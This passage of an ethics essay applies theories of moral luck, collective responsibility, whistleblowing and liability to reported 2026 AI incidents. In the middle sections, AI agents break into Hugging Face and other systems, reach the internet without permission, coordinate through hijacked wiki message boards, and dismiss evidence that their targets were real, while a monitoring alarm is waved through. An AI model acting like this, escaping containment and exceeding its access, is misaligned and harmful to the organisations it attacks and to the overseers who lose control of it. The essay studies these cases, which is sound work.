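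They can't investigate forever, though. A rough test is to compare the cost of finding out with the harm it might prevent. Suppose another round of testing costs $10 million and has a one-in-1,000 chance of revealing a 1% risk of extinction, in which case the company would cancel the release:

0.001 × 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000 expected deaths avoided

The test would cost $125 for each expected death avoided, so skipping it would be inexcusable. Skipping a tenth round that almost certainly wouldn't change anyone's mind is much easier to excuse.

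Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June about agents (AI models working on their own) that were using an improvised message board to move through OpenAI's network. On-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. A month earlier, another team had seen an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The unauthorized internet access was a clear sign even at the time that containment had failed, although hindsight does make warnings look clearer than they were.

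### When the gamble comes off

Clifford then supposes that the ship was sound after all and made many safe voyages. He thinks the owner would be just as guilty and "would only have been not found out".

If two people drive home equally drunk and one of them kills a child who runs into the road, that driver may go to prison for years while the other gets a fine. The philosopher Thomas Nagel used cases like this to describe moral luck, which occurs when we judge people partly by things they don't control. If blame requires control, the two drivers are equally to blame, yet almost everyone feels that the one who killed a child has done something worse.

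One way to reconcile these intuitions is to separate being blameworthy from being answerable. The drivers are equally blameworthy, but only the one who killed the child owes the parents an explanation, an apology and whatever repair is possible.

A bad outcome can also be evidence of recklessness, but a good outcome is very weak evidence of care when the danger is a rare disaster. Suppose we think it equally likely that a release carried a 1% risk or a 0.01% risk. After it goes well, the probability that the risk was 1% is:

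0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.9999) = 49.8%

It was 50% before the release, so surviving has told us almost nothing.

The reason to ignore luck is stronger when the risk is human extinction. If people were to blame only when the harm occurred, nobody could blame anyone for risking extinction, because nobody would be left to do so if it happened, so any blame has to be for taking the risk. The law could still sensibly punish recklessness less severely when it causes no harm, since it is harder to prove and far more people are guilty of it.

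Benton, who worked on Anthropic's safety team, thinks it is "partly a matter of luck" that the company has not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's. If so, Anthropic deserves little credit for that difference, though each company controlled how it responded after discovering a problem.

### The problem of many hands

The person on call at OpenAI on 27 June may not have known what the other team had seen in May. That team may not have had the power to stop the tests, and the managers who did may not have heard about either warning. If so, each of them has a partial excuse.

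So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. Ibo van de Poel, who applies the idea to engineering, defines it more strictly, as a case where it is reasonable to hold a group responsible for an outcome but not to hold any individual member responsible.

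Thompson would blame individuals according to what they caused and whether they acted willingly and knowingly. He rejects two common alternatives: blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy, even if they could not have known, and blaming the group as a whole, which in practice often means blaming nobody. His approach doesn't require dividing a fixed amount of blame into shares, since two people who push a car off a cliff together can each be fully to blame.

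Blaming individuals can miss faults in how an organisation makes decisions. Suppose a company has three people on its release committee, and it releases a model if a majority thinks the monitoring works and a majority thinks the access controls work:

| Member | Does the monitoring work? | Do the access controls work? | Is the release safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
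| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The company goes ahead with the release even though two of the three members think it is unsafe. Philip Pettit uses votes with this structure to argue that a group can have judgements that differ from its members', and that we can therefore hold the group itself responsible. A company also outlasts its staff, so it can still owe something after everyone involved has left. But a fine falls on shareholders who may have known nothing. Somebody also chose the voting rule, and if the second and third members noticed what was happening and kept quiet, they are to blame as well.

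Iris Marion Young, writing about clothes made in sweatshops, argued that everyone who takes part in an unjust system shares a responsibility to change it, whether or not they did anything blameworthy. People with more power over the system, or more to gain from it, should do more. She was less interested in blame, which she worried makes people defensive. Martha Nussbaum objected that if people are responsible only for what they do next, they can fail to act year after year without ever being at fault.

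The three approaches give these answers about the hospital deaths:

| Who | Blame for their own part | If the company is the agent | What Young would ask of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | A great deal, for overriding a known warning | The company is to blame too | Give someone else the power to stop a release |
| Safety team | Little or none | The company ignored its own experts | Press for that power |
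| Engineer | Some, if the danger was obvious | None separately | Raise concerns and organise colleagues |
| Investor | Some, for the threat | May lose money through a fine | Make funding depend on safety |
| Legislature | Some, for ignoring the danger | A separate body, also open to blame | Pass the bill |

The legislature can be at fault even if it did nothing, because its job is to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* lists the failure of legislatures to deal with pressing problems among its examples of group wrongdoing. Fault is less clear in a real case from 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required yearly outside audits of leading AI companies. Mission Local reports that eight members of Congress had urged him to intervene and called the dangers "hypothetical". They were hypothetical at the time,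 which is a partial excuse, but safety laws are meant to deal with dangers before they are real.

Thompson's approach seems the right place to start because it distinguishes the chief executive from the people who tried to stop the release. Young's is more useful for working out what the engineer should do next.

### Refusing, resigning and speaking out

The safety team wrote a memo, and its members might wonder if that was enough. The business philosopher Richard De George proposed a well-known test for going public. Employees may go public if their company is about to do serious harm and they have told their superiors and tried every other internal route. They *must* do so only if they also have evidence that would convince an impartial outsider, and good reason to think that speaking out will work.

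The last two conditions are hard to meet for an unprecedented risk. If the safety team's evidence is a 1% estimate that other experts dispute, De George would let its members speak but wouldn't require it. That seems too lenient when millions of lives are at stake, since even a small chance of preventing the release could matter a great deal. But the duty has to take account of what the employee stands to lose, so an engineer whose visa depends on the job has a better excuse for silence than a wealthy founder.

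Refusing a particular task is a smaller step than resigning. It works best if the employee explains why and colleagues refuse too. Resigning ends the employee's part in the project, but it also removes someone who might have objected next time. Benton describes many safety researchers at AI companies as trapped in a dilemma much like George the chemist's.

Several employees left AI companies in late summer 2026. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Benton explained his own departure in public two weeks after leaving. He joined METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and called on companies to report near misses as well as accidents. Josh Engels also left Google DeepMind for METR, after turning down offers from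 Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). Benton's and Engels' departures were more than symbolic because both moved to jobs where they could check the companies from outside. Other employees spoke up without leaving, and more than 1,000 signed a letter calling for slower development.

Companies and governments can make it safer to speak up. California's 2025 law, passed after the veto, protects whistleblowers inside AI companies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A company that punishes people for raising concerns takes on more of the blame for any harm they would have warned it about.

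### What companies disclosed in 2026

When something goes wrong, the people responsible owe the victims a prompt account of what happened, because victims can't protect themselves from a break-in they don't know about. They also owe an explanation of why it happened, an apology if they were at fault, and repair. The incidents of 2026 show how companies handled these obligations when hardly any law governed their response.

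Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its models were responsible. It said it was working with Hugging Face to investigate and repair the damage, had told a software supplier about the flaw the models had used, and would publish a technical report, which came out in August.

The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The company says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it found three break-ins on 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed anything. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January.

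Both companies volunteered a good deal of information but left gaps. OpenAI officials had known for weeks about an earlier incident in which the company's agents took over a German website but had not disclosed it, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed AI breakout*. Some people familiar with the matter said that legal advisers had resisted a wider inquiry, but OpenAI denied this. After the story came out, OpenAI said its disclosure practices "need to expand", according to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*.

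A company's explanation can be wrong as well as late. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to a fault in its models, which had been told they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but its first explanation was also more comfortable for the company, which is a reason to let outsiders investigate. It agreed to give METR wide access to records and staff. OpenAI had let METR and another group investigate earlier, but under limits that excluded the evidence most relevant to blame. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed to look at only 18 days and not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

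The companies' announcements in July included no apology. OpenAI wrote in its headline that it and Hugging Face would "partner to address" the incident, which understates what OpenAI owed a company its models had broken into, although Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its help. Anthropic wrote that, in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture", it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Engineers avoid blame in such reviews so that colleagues will admit mistakes, which is a good rule inside a company. But the organisations whose data the models took never agreed to that rule, and they can still ask who was at fault.

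The companies may have had no legal duty to tell the state. Arnold and Llerena explain that laws in California, New York and Illinois define four kinds of reportable incident. Three require actual harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A Californian official told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". A government would probably know about an incident that killed 50 people even without a report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) concludes that California will have to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

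### Liability and its limit

If a company does not make amends, its victims can sue. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's cybersecurity agency, says an ordinary security company could face lawsuits for similar mistakes (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*). Under negligence rules, victims have to prove that the company was careless, but under strict liability, which often applies to blasting with explosives, the company pays even if it was careful. Strict liability largely avoids the problem of many hands, because the court doesn't need to know which employee missed which warning. California's 2025 law contains neither rule for AI disasters. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators traded away its liability provisions.

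Liability encourages care only up to the value of the company. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion plans a release with a one-in-1,000 chance of killing 100 million people, and a court would value each life at $10 million:

expected harm: 0.001 × 100,000,000 × $10 million = $1 trillion

expected payment: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

A safety measure that cost $10 billion and halved the risk would prevent $500 billion of expected harm. But it would save the company only $500 million in expected payments, so a company that cared only about money wouldn't buy it.

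One proposed remedy is compulsory insurance, which a company would have to buy before releasing a model. An insurer with its own money at stake would inspect the safeguards and charge more for dangerous models. American nuclear plants already work partly like this. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance, and the operators share the cost of a worse accident through a fund of about $16 billion. The law limits what the industry has to pay beyond that.

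Insurers, however, set prices from past losses, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. They can also go bankrupt, and all the world's insurers together couldn't pay for 100 million deaths, so they would either refuse to cover the release or cover only a small part of the loss. A strict insurance requirement would then amount to a ban, and a legislature that wants a ban should vote for one openly.

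The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay for near misses. If a model causes a small harm in a way that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add damages for the risk the company took. Suppose the release has only a one-in-a-million chance of the same disaster, and a 50% chance of causing a smaller incident that reveals the danger:

expected harm: 0.000001 × $1,000 trillion = $1 billion

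damages for the incident: $1 billion ÷ 0.5 = $2 billion

On average, the company would then pay for the full risk while it still had the money. But for the one-in-1,000 risk, the damages would be $2 trillion, twice what the company is worth. Near-miss damages therefore work best for fairly small risks and fail for the largest ones, which a regulator would have to stop beforehand.

Judges would also have to estimate the risk, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of thousands. American courts rarely allow punitive damages of more than nine times the actual loss, so legislatures would probably have to change the law. A company that expects to pay billions for a near miss also has a strong reason not to look for one. Anthropic found its first three cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs, when none of the victims had complained. A legislature could reduce the damages for companies that report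 their own near misses and raise them for companies that wait until a journalist finds out.
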